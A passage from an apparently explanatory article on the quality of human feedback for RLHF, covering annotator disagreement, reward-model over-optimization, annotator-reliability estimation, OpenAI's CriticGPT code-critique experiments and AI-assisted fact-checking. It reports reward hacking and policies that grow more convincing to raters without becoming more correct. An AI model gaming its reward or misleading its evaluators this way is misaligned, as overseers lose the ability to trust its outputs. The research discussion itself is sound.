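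Dropping every disputed item therefore seems to have removed useful comparisons. Gooding and Mansoor argue that annotators agree when one summary is much better than the other, so a reward model trained only on such pairs can rely on superficial cues. It then gets little training in distinguishing between two decent summaries, which it must do once the policy improves. The poor results from the low-agreement set are less surprising, because when annotators split 11 to 11, any single label is essentially random.

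The evidence for this explanation is fairly thin. Gooding and Mansoor say the random sample was similar to the set with a spread of agreement, yet the two reward models' correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. Such a large gap between similar datasets suggests that the other differences in the table could also be partly due to chance. ROUGE is also a weak measure of quality, and Stiennon and colleagues used human preferences partly to avoid relying on it. Still, the study gives developers a reason not to filter by default, since a random sample did about as well as a carefully balanced one.

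Filtering by agreement can also make shared errors worse. Suppose three annotators label each pair in the hidden-bug example and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. The buggy answer wins 56% of individual labels but 67% of the unanimous verdicts.

### When the reward model becomes the target

The harder developers optimize a policy against a reward model, the more the reward model's errors matter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the policy's answers were actually improving.

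The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and fitted a curve to each of two methods. One method, best-of-n, draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

best-of-n: gain in gold reward = d · (a − b·d)

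reinforcement learning: gain in gold reward = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. In each formula, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how quickly over-optimization offsets that rise. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, for example, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more would produce worse answers with higher proxy scores. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size, so the researchers could predict the peak.

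This experiment is now old and used a small policy, so its constants are a poor guide to current systems. The rise and fall has also appeared elsewhere, including in DPO. The effect of policy size is less clear. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), policy size made little difference in the 2022 experiment, which compared only two sizes. In a later study of DPO and similar methods, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion. Other research, however, found that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards more. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but that each round helps less than the one before.

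The 2022 paper didn't find a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, they prove, in a simplified model, that the best possible gain grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

Extra optimization therefore helps only until K reaches about log M, when the policy has used up the information in the labels. The test of this rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, proxy models of up to 4 billion parameters, and selection of the best of up to 8,192 answers.

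The peak gold reward grew very slowly with the number of labels, M. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and one based on log M explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Doubling M from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by less than 3%. The growth had the same shape when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, but the policies were not necessarily equally good. Aouad and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning or human labels, and list both as future work.

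Over-optimization doesn't require annotator errors. In the noiseless experiments, the labels always favored the answer with the higher gold-model score, but the gold reward still rose and then fell as optimization continued. This happens because a proxy trained on limited data makes mistakes even when every label is correct.

These experiments also can't detect an error that annotators share, because they treat the gold model's scores as correct. If the gold model had learned from annotators who overlook hidden bugs and like polish, a policy that wrote more polished but still buggy code would earn a rising gold score, and the curve would look like a success. Wen and colleagues could detect a similar failure because they had an answer key. Their policies became more convincing without becoming more correct.

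### Estimating whom to trust

The simplest remedy for annotators' errors is to collect several labels for each comparison and take the majority. This assumes that annotators are right more often than not and that their errors are independent. When 56% of annotators choose the buggy answer, a majority of three chooses it 59% of the time, and the majority of a larger panel chooses it even more often.

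A majority vote also gives careless annotators as much say as careful ones. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, instead estimate each annotator's reliability while training the model. Their method treats every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(annotator i gives label y) = e_i · P_model(y) + (1 − e_i) / K

Here K is the number of possible labels and e_i is the annotator's reliability, between 0 and 1. Training estimates the reliabilities together with the model, adjusting both to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If an annotator's labels often match the model's predictions, e_i rises and those labels have more influence on the model. If they don't match, e_i falls and the method treats the labels as guesses. The method doesn't need repeated labels for the same item or an answer key.

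Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the accuracy of the estimates by simulating annotators who answered multiple-choice questions correctly 90%, 50% or 10% of the time.

| Question set | Options | Estimate for 90% annotator | Estimate for 50% annotator | Estimate for 10% annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 4 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
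| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The method ranked the annotators correctly every time. It estimated the best annotator's reliability well on questions with three or more options, but badly on PIQA, which has two. That is a concern for RLHF, where most comparisons have two options. REALM trains models to choose from a fixed list of labels and has not been tested for training reward models.

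On real labels, REALM helped when annotators varied a lot in quality. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on crowdworkers' judgments of whether Wikipedia comments contained personal attacks. They used one label per comment, drawn from the 150 most accurate and the 150 least accurate workers. Accuracy was 92.4% with REALM, 84.7% with ordinary training and 96.3% with training on the correct labels. Choosing the two extremes made the workers easier to tell apart than they would be in most projects. On emotion labels from 82 trained annotators of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

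Majority voting could do worse than no correction. On the related task of rating comments as toxic, neutral or healthy, training on the majority label gave 66.6% accuracy, while training on every label separately gave 70.8%.

One simulation seems to show REALM recovering from an error that most annotators share. On PIQA, two of three annotators gave the wrong answer 90% of the time. Ordinary training on these labels brought the largest model down to 26% accuracy, well below guessing. With REALM, it reached 76%, close to the 78% it reached with correct labels.

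The labels can't explain this success, because they fit the reversed answers better than the right ones. The model could probably already produce many of the right answers after its earlier training, so the method gave more weight to the one annotator who agreed with it. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy dropped to about 40% when the reliability estimates adjusted slowly, which suggests that the method has to identify the good annotator before the bad labels overwrite what the model learned earlier. A model that can already detect a kind of bug might therefore withstand some bad labels, but this wouldn't help with bugs that neither the model nor the annotators can detect.

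Hosseini and colleagues' method shows why the majority usually prevails. It can also reverse the labels of a consistently backward annotator. The reward model starts by giving everything a score of zero, so good annotators can't yet be distinguished from bad ones. All the annotators influence the scores equally, and the larger group determines the direction. The trust values separate only after this, rising for annotators who agree with the emerging scores and falling for those who don't.

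If most annotators miss the same bug, the few who catch it will seem unreliable. A single trust value per annotator limits the damage when such bugs are rare, because careful annotators still agree with the others on everything else. But in a dataset of difficult code, the method could give the least weight to the people who checked the code most thoroughly. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested "systematic" errors, but each simulated annotator had a different one, so they didn't test errors that most annotators share.

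*RE-PO* applies a similar idea to preference labels for language models. Hosseini and colleagues describe a method that alternates between estimating which labels are correct and estimating how reliable each annotator is, then gives doubtful labels less weight in training. The method has the same weakness, because its estimates depend on what most of the labels have in common.

### Keeping the disagreement

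Reliability estimates don't suit contested items, because an annotator with unusual taste isn't making mistakes. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model four sub-models that can learn different standards, and weights their scores according to the behavior being judged. In simulated robotics, this produced policies with the best average performance in all three groups of tasks, although other methods did better on some individual tasks. The weights don't depend on who is judging, so a behavior still gets a single score when two people disagree about it.

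Another approach is to predict a range of scores for each answer, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does this by giving each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The chance that answer A beats answer B is then

P(A beats B) = Σ_s P(A is rated s) · P(B is rated below s)

where the sum runs over all the ratings. Suppose A has an equal chance of being rated 2 or 9, and B is always rated 5. Each wins half the time. An ordinary reward model would give them the same score, but here A's two peaks show that people either love it or hate it.

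The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 across four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o. These scores show that the method predicts preferences well, but they don't show whether its distributions reflect how annotators disagree, because each benchmark pair has only one answer labelled as better. To test that, researchers would have to compare the predicted spread with many people's ratings of the same answers.

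The formula also assumes that the ratings of the two answers are independent, but someone who dislikes long answers would mark down both if both were long. Comparisons alone may not reveal the shape of the distribution either. If A and B each win half the time, A could be the divisive answer, B could be, or annotators could be choosing at random.

An error that all annotators share would not even widen the distribution. If everyone overlooks the bug and likes the polish, the buggy answer gets a narrow distribution near the top of the scale, just as an excellent answer would.

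## The CriticGPT experiments on reviewing code

Proponents of AI-written critiques assume that a criticism of an answer is easier to judge than the answer itself. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested such critiques on summaries at OpenAI. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code with a critic called CriticGPT.

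### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained language models to critique short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, by imitating critiques that people had written. In one example, the summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

In the main experiment, contractors listed every fault they could find in a summary. Half of them also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. The assisted contractors listed about 50% more faults in about the same time. They edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

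Contractors might have accepted false complaints, so a longer list is not necessarily better. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write some summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw. These writers described the flaw and later judged what the other contractors had reported.

| Deliberately flawed summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
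| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of valid complaints hardly changed, but contractors made more complaints overall. The figures imply that false complaints also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried critiques on the usual RLHF task of choosing the better answer. They treated the combined verdict of five unassisted people as correct and checked whether critiques brought a single person closer to it. Critiques written by people helped significantly. Model-written critiques produced small gains that could have been chance, although comparisons went faster with them. The test was also harsh, because if a critique exposed a flaw that all five people had missed, anyone who believed it would have been marked wrong.

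### Noticing a flaw and stating it

A critic can help only with the flaws it describes. To test whether their models could detect flaws that their critiques left out, Saunders and colleagues sampled two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person rated how serious each critique was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious critique.

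Choosing summaries by the model's ratings gave better results than choosing them by its critiques. The gap was about the same for small and large models, so there was no sign that scale alone would close it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concludes that the models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

That may overstate what the models know. Saunders and colleagues mention that a model might recognize a contractor's writing style and guess that this person's answers tend to have faults. It would then rate answers accurately without having noticed any particular fault to state. The gap was also reversed on two artificial tasks, adding six-digit numbers and answering multiple-choice reading questions. One likely reason is that an automatic check removed false critiques on those tasks, while nothing corrected the ratings.

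McAleese and colleagues found something similar with code when they trained classifiers to tell whether a person had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A model's critiques can therefore reveal problems that its yes-or-no verdict misses.

### A file outside the safe directory

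CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that reads a request and a piece of code, then quotes lines from the code and comments on them. One request was for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's function converts the requested path to its full form and uses `startswith()` to check whether it begins with the characters "/safedir".

This stops the most obvious attack. In the path "/safedir/../etc/passwd", the two dots mean "go up one level", so the full form is "/etc/passwd" and the function rejects it. But the function opens "/safedir_private/salaries.txt", which is in a different directory, because `startswith()` only checks that the path begins with the characters "/safedir" and ignores where the directory's name ends.

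CriticGPT quoted this line and warned that users could exploit it "with symlinks or by naming directories similarly". It recommended `os.path.commonpath()`, which returns the deepest directory that two paths share. The reviewed function can then allow access to "/safedir/notes.txt", which shares "/safedir" with the path "/safedir", and refuse access to "/safedir_private/salaries.txt", which shares only "/" with it.

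The recommendation doesn't deal with symlinks, which are directory entries that point to a file elsewhere. A link in "/safedir" may point to "/etc/passwd", but the link's own path is inside "/safedir". Since `commonpath()` compares only the paths, it would let the link through. A programmer would have to resolve links first, for instance with `os.path.realpath()`. CriticGPT allowed for this by adding "or a more robust method".

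An annotator can choose between two answers without a complete repair. The comment identifies one line and two ways around it, and the annotator can confirm the first way by testing a single path. CriticGPT's other comments on the function were less useful. One was a warning that opening the file only for reading might create vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT overstated the severity of these other issues.

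### How OpenAI trained the critic

In the first step of training, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just caught it in a review. Each description served as a reference bug, a known error for checking critiques. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered program and were supposed to confirm that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce this requirement strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

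The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF, with critiques in place of chatbot answers:

1. Models wrote several critiques of each altered program.
2. The contractor who had inserted the bug rated three of these critiques, along with their own description of the bug, on scales from 1 to 7. The questions covered whether a critique caught the reference bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained an invented problem or a nitpick, and how good it was overall.
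3. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings. It also trained on ordinary ChatGPT preference data.
4. PPO, the same algorithm that trained InstructGPT, adjusted the critic toward critiques with high scores.
5. A search chose the final critique.

For the search, a program makes the critic begin by quoting a passage and samples four versions of what follows. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes each continue by quoting another passage, and samples four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The program picks the one with the highest value of

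reward-model score + λ · number of quoted passages

where λ is a bonus for length. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with four comments scores 0.7. If λ is 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 1.1. If λ is 0.2, the longer one wins by 1.5 to 1.4. OpenAI could therefore make the critic more or less talkative without retraining it. In the standard setting, critiques commented on four passages on average.

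### Critic, contractor and both together

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that labeled data for ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. The programs were short, with answers in the training data averaging fewer than 400 tokens, or perhaps 40 lines. Haste may explain some of what Wen and colleagues' student programmers missed in ten minutes, but it is much less likely to explain what these contractors missed.

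The contractors still caught far fewer inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT did when told to write a critique. On this code, other contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues looked through the human critiques and attributed most of the difference to the critiques' brevity, followed by the contractors' unfamiliarity with particular programming libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

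CriticGPT had an advantage because it was trained on bugs of this kind. ChatGPT was not, so its lead over the contractors is stronger evidence that unaided people miss bugs a model can find. The contractors tried to choose bugs that a critic sometimes missed, which should have put both models at a disadvantage. McAleese and colleagues also roughly extrapolated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many inserted bugs as the critic did after reinforcement learning.

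Inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own, so a second test used errors in ChatGPT's code that an annotator had already caught. Contractors compared critiques of the same program without knowing who had written each critique, but they saw a description of the known bug.

| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | Preference for the one named first | Approximate 95% interval |
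|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against unaided contractor | 62.8% | 58–67% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against unaided contractor | 60.4% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 57–69% |

The paper reports 69% intervals, which cover about one standard error on either side. The table widens them to the more usual 95%.

The 60% figure is easy to misread. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says at the start that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time", and explains further down that the figure refers to preferences. heise online's *CriticGPT* reported that people who used both models for coding performed 60 percent better than people who used only ChatGPT. The experiment measured how often critiques written with CriticGPT's help were preferred to those written without it, not coding performance or the size of any improvement. Ties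 counted as half a win, so the preference rate would be 60% even if assistance had made no difference to four critiques in five and improved only the fifth.

Preferences are also an awkward measure of CriticGPT, because it was trained on ratings from the same pool of people and had learned to write what such people like. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that style affects preference rates and can make a model look better than it is. The question about missed problems is more specific. On that question, the assisted contractors did substantially better than the unaided ones, but no better than CriticGPT alone.

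Assisted contractors started with CriticGPT's comments filled in. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often added one of their own. They therefore mostly filtered the model's list, and a bug that CriticGPT had missed would probably stay missed. If every annotator works from the same critic's comments, their remaining errors will be less independent, so a majority vote will correct fewer of them.

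### Bugs caught and bugs invented

The filtering was still valuable, because CriticGPT produced many more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs (reported problems that don't exist) than people did. ChatGPT did worse than CriticGPT, and contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques fell between CriticGPT and unaided contractors.

False alarms can take work to recognize. In one example, a person had written functions to encrypt and decrypt text with the Python library PyCryptodome. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that the program discarded the authentication tag, a value that shows whether anyone has altered the encrypted message. It also raised a false alarm, complaining that the program risked confusion with an outdated library by importing PyCryptodome under the name "Crypto" instead of its "preferred" name, "Cryptodome".

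McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which one. The complaint about the name is the more likely candidate, because PyCryptodome does install under the name "Crypto", and "Cryptodome" belongs to a sister package. But the outdated library also used "Crypto", so the warning about confusion has some basis. An annotator who didn't know these libraries would have to look this up to reject one comment.

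Critiques that make more claims catch more bugs and also invent more. Suppose that each comment independently has a 20% chance of catching the reference bug and a 15% chance of being an invention. Suppose also that a human editor deletes half of the inventions but mistakenly deletes a tenth of the comments that catch the bug. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| Critique | Catches the bug | Contains an invented bug |
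|---|---|---|
| Two comments | 36% | 28% |
| Four comments | 59% | 48% |
| Four comments, edited by a person | 55% | 27% |

Editing reduces false alarms to the level of the short critique while keeping most of the long critique's success at finding the bug. The real results were broadly similar. Contractors working with CriticGPT combined thoroughness and accuracy better than the models did alone at any setting of the length bonus.

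With reinforcement learning but no search, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but could also be less thorough on naturally occurring bugs. Adding the search restored the thoroughness but produced more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would be best for training a chatbot. Finding out would require collecting separate labels and training a separate policy for each setting, which they considered too expensive. Thoroughness can't be the only goal, because a critic that invents bugs too often can leave annotators worse off than having no critic, as in the earlier example of polished code with a hidden bug.

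### Problems in "flawless" answers

Both test sets consisted of known bugs. To look for errors that annotators had missed, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code, so they fell outside the subject CriticGPT had been trained on.

Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without seeing a critique and gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

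The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, whereas the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that critiques quadruple the number of errors found. The paper doesn't report how many answers CriticGPT flagged. If it flagged a quarter of them, the confirmed problems would amount to 6% of all the answers, no more than a plain second look would find, but with three-quarters less reviewing. If it flagged nearly all of them, it would have found almost four times as many problems as a plain second look.

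Confirmation by a contractor is also weaker evidence than a match with an answer key. OpenAI's announcement says that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem, and some of the 24% may be such mistakes. The result shows that contractors often changed their assessment when they saw a specific complaint, but not how often they were right to do so.

### Raters who know where the bug is

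Training a critic requires people to judge critiques, and they disagree about critiques as well as answers. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, contractors agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques of a summary was more helpful, which was no higher than their agreement on which of two summaries was better.

McAleese and colleagues found that raters often disagreed about which critique was better when they compared critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code that had received a low rating, with no bug specified. Raters agreed considerably more when the code had an inserted bug and they had a description of it. They agreed most on whether a critique had caught that bug, and less on whether it was thorough or contained nitpicks.

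With the "/safedir" function, for example, raters who already know that a similarly named directory gets past the check can quickly see whether a critique mentions it. Raters who don't know this have to decide which of several complaints are true and whether all of them miss something worse. That amounts to reviewing the code themselves, the task critiques were supposed to make easier.

To test how much the inserted bugs mattered for training, McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs, although GPT-4 graded this test and no people checked the result. The researchers suspect that lower agreement among raters produced a poorer reward model, which fits the evidence that noisy labels shrink the score differences a policy trains on. Another possible cause, which the paper mentions elsewhere,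 is that many unaltered answers contain no serious bug, so critiques of them give a critic less to learn from. Training on naturally occurring bugs with expert descriptions would help separate the two explanations.

Inserting bugs is a clever way around the annotators' limits, because it is easier to break a program in a known way than to discover how it is broken. However, the inserted bug only helps raters check whether a critique caught that bug. They have to judge any other complaints in the critique unaided. The ratings for hallucinated bugs have the same weakness, because they rely on people recognizing that a plausible complaint is false.

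The method also favors the kinds of bugs that people think to insert. Before the search was added, CriticGPT had learned to leave many types of error out of its critiques because they were rare among the inserted bugs. Reference bugs are also available only in training and testing, so annotators labeling new answers aren't told where the bug is.

### Competition problems

In the experiment most directly relevant to RLHF, McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help people pick the better of two programs. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to difficult competition problems until they had pairs in which one program passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Some also saw a critique of each program.

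The critiques made no significant difference. Contractors were less accurate on harder problems, which left plenty of room for the critiques to help, but the critics could not spot the bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to having drawn many samples to find each correct solution but only one critique of each program. They also used an early critic without the search, so the finished CriticGPT might have done better.

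This result appears in an appendix, but it deserves more weight because it comes from the only experiment in the paper that checked people's choices against an answer key. Saunders and colleagues had also found no clear gain when they tried to improve comparisons with model-written critiques. Both projects got their strong results by asking people to find faults or judge critiques, and neither showed that AI-written critiques make preference labels more accurate.

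*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also studied competition code, but with much newer models and with a weaker AI model as the judge instead of a person. A stronger model wrote and defended a solution, a critic then agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they identify correct and incorrect solutions.

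On code, adding a critic raised the score by 14 points in one of three model pairings, or by 7 points with simpler instructions, and hardly changed it in the other two. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, both pairings gained 14 to 16 points. Where critics helped, judges approved wrong solutions less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. For RLHF, approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones. A single critique produced most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

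Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. This is a plausible explanation for the 2024 result, since a critic that cannot find the bug cannot help the judge. The researchers treat the condition as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Human judges may also respond differently to a mistaken critique.

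### Policies, whole codebases and agents

McAleese and colleagues say the ideal experiment would train one policy on labels from annotators who had critiques and another on labels from annotators who did not, then compare the code the two policies write. They could not afford this experiment, so they assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better policy, while acknowledging that a critic may add consistent biases of its own.

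That comparison still seems to be missing from the published literature. The nearest work concerns video captions and reverses the roles. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model drafted detailed captions and trained people critiqued them. The model then revised each caption using the critique, and the people corrected the critique again if the new caption was still wrong. The researchers used the drafts, critiques and revisions to train a captioning model.

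Cen and colleagues found that the trained model did better when the critiques were accurate, complete and constructive. This supports the assumption that better feedback leads to a better model. However, the feedback came from people and included a corrected caption as well as a preference between two captions. A critic that helps an annotator choose between two programs provides much less information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also combines people and models, but it uses human-verified labels to guide language models as they label more data, so it doesn't isolate how a critique affects a person's judgment.

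CriticGPT was also limited to short programs. It saw one block of code at a time and couldn't look at other files, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" and describe a newer reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run the code.

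The 2024 experiments also did not cover agents, which carry out a task over many steps and may change a program repeatedly before anyone sees it. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) tests critics that advise a coding agent while it works. When Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the critic, detailed critiques led to better results than general guidance. But with detailed critiques, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final code from the critic in 23 of 50 tasks, compared with one of 50 with general guidance.

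The critic had in effect written part of the solution, so the better results don't show that the agent had learned to recognize its own mistakes. Copying also weakens the critic as a check. If the same model later reviews the finished code for an annotator, it will be reviewing some of its own work and may miss the same bugs it missed while writing it.

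## Experiments with raters who get AI help

The CriticGPT experiments did not show whether AI help makes people's choices more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied this question on a simpler task, deciding whether a single sentence is true. They measured the accuracy of people alone, an AI rater alone and several combinations of the two against the same answer key.

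Their 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the answer key. The AI rater was a version of Gemini trained on human-written fact-checks. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

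The human raters were 475 crowdworkers from the recruitment site Prolific, whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote of five or six was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI was right 87.7% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.)

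### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues then divided the work. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the crowdworkers' majority vote otherwise. This sent 280 sentences, about 15%, to people. On those sentences the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the vote, and overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain is easy to calculate:

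gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share)

Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, which amounts to 30 more sentences judged correctly.

Routing works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and people struggle less than the AI with the same sentences. Both were true here. People's accuracy was also lower on the 280 sentences than on the rest, but it fell much less than the AI's.

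The method can't catch the AI's confident mistakes, because people don't check sentences where its confidence is above the threshold. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were on such sentences, so even perfect crowdworkers would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. The confidence score measures how consistently the AI reaches the same verdict, so if a web page misleads it on every run, the error gets a high score. The 89.3% figure is also slightly inflated, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result.

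### Quotations without a verdict

People might do better still on the difficult sentences if they could see the AI's output, even though the AI was less accurate than they were. Jain and colleagues split a pool of crowdworkers into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows the accuracy of individual crowdworkers in five of the groups.

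| Help shown | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

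The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Only the quotations produced a statistically significant improvement over working unaided.

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict led them to over-rely on it, that is, to accept its judgment when it was wrong and their own would have been right. Their accuracy rose by about 15 points when the AI was right and fell by about 16 when it was wrong. Because the AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, the gains added 9 points to average accuracy and the losses removed more than 6.

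The balance would be very different without routing. If people had reacted the same way across all 1,918 sentences, where the AI was right 88% of the time, they would have gained about 13 points and lost 2. Routing removes most of the sentences on which people gain by trusting the AI, so a form of help that looks best on a whole dataset can be a poor choice for the cases people judge.

Crowdworkers over-relied on the AI even though the instructions warned them that it made mistakes and the screen labeled each verdict as possibly incorrect. They still over-relied on it when they were shown its confidence, which was low for all these sentences, and when they were offered a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right.

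A sample screen from the study suggests why quotations were safer. The sentence being checked is about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. One quotation gives their vitamin C content as 5 to 50 milligrams per 100 grams, another gives 58.8, and a third puts an adult's daily need at 40. The AI uses only the 58.8 figure in its reasoning and concludes that the sentence is accurate. Someone who sees the quotations without that conclusion has to compare the numbers, and may notice that some strawberries contain very little vitamin C. Jain and colleagues add that the AI may have found sound evidence even when it drew the wrong conclusion.

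A repeat of the quotations experiment used 264 people to get enough votes per sentence for a majority vote. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. Using the majority vote for the sentences sent to people raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

### Raters who had practice

The quotations probably caused only part of that increase. The 89.3% came from the first round of the study, while the 91.3% came from a later round open to everyone who had already taken part, some of whom had become better at checking facts.

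In a further round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% on the 280 difficult sentences. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with unaided votes gave 90.3%, a gain of half the earlier two-point increase. Adding quotations raised this to 90.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Showing individuals the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70.0%.

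Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, both on this task and on other teams' fact-checking. Weaker crowdworkers may also have dropped out. Either way, the AI's evidence could improve the better raters' accuracy less, while its mistakes could still reduce it just as much. This is a concern for RLHF because contractors may label answers for months, while most experiments on AI help use newcomers.

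The AI rater also dates from 2024. People would probably outperform a stronger one on fewer sentences, and those sentences would be harder to find. Even in this study, people with help did not beat the AI on the full set. The combination did better only because the AI made most of the decisions alone.

### Arguments for both sides

An annotator who reads a critique sees only one side of the argument. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. The second model could, for example, have told an annotator that CriticGPT was wrong about the preferred name of a Python library. Supporters of debate hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

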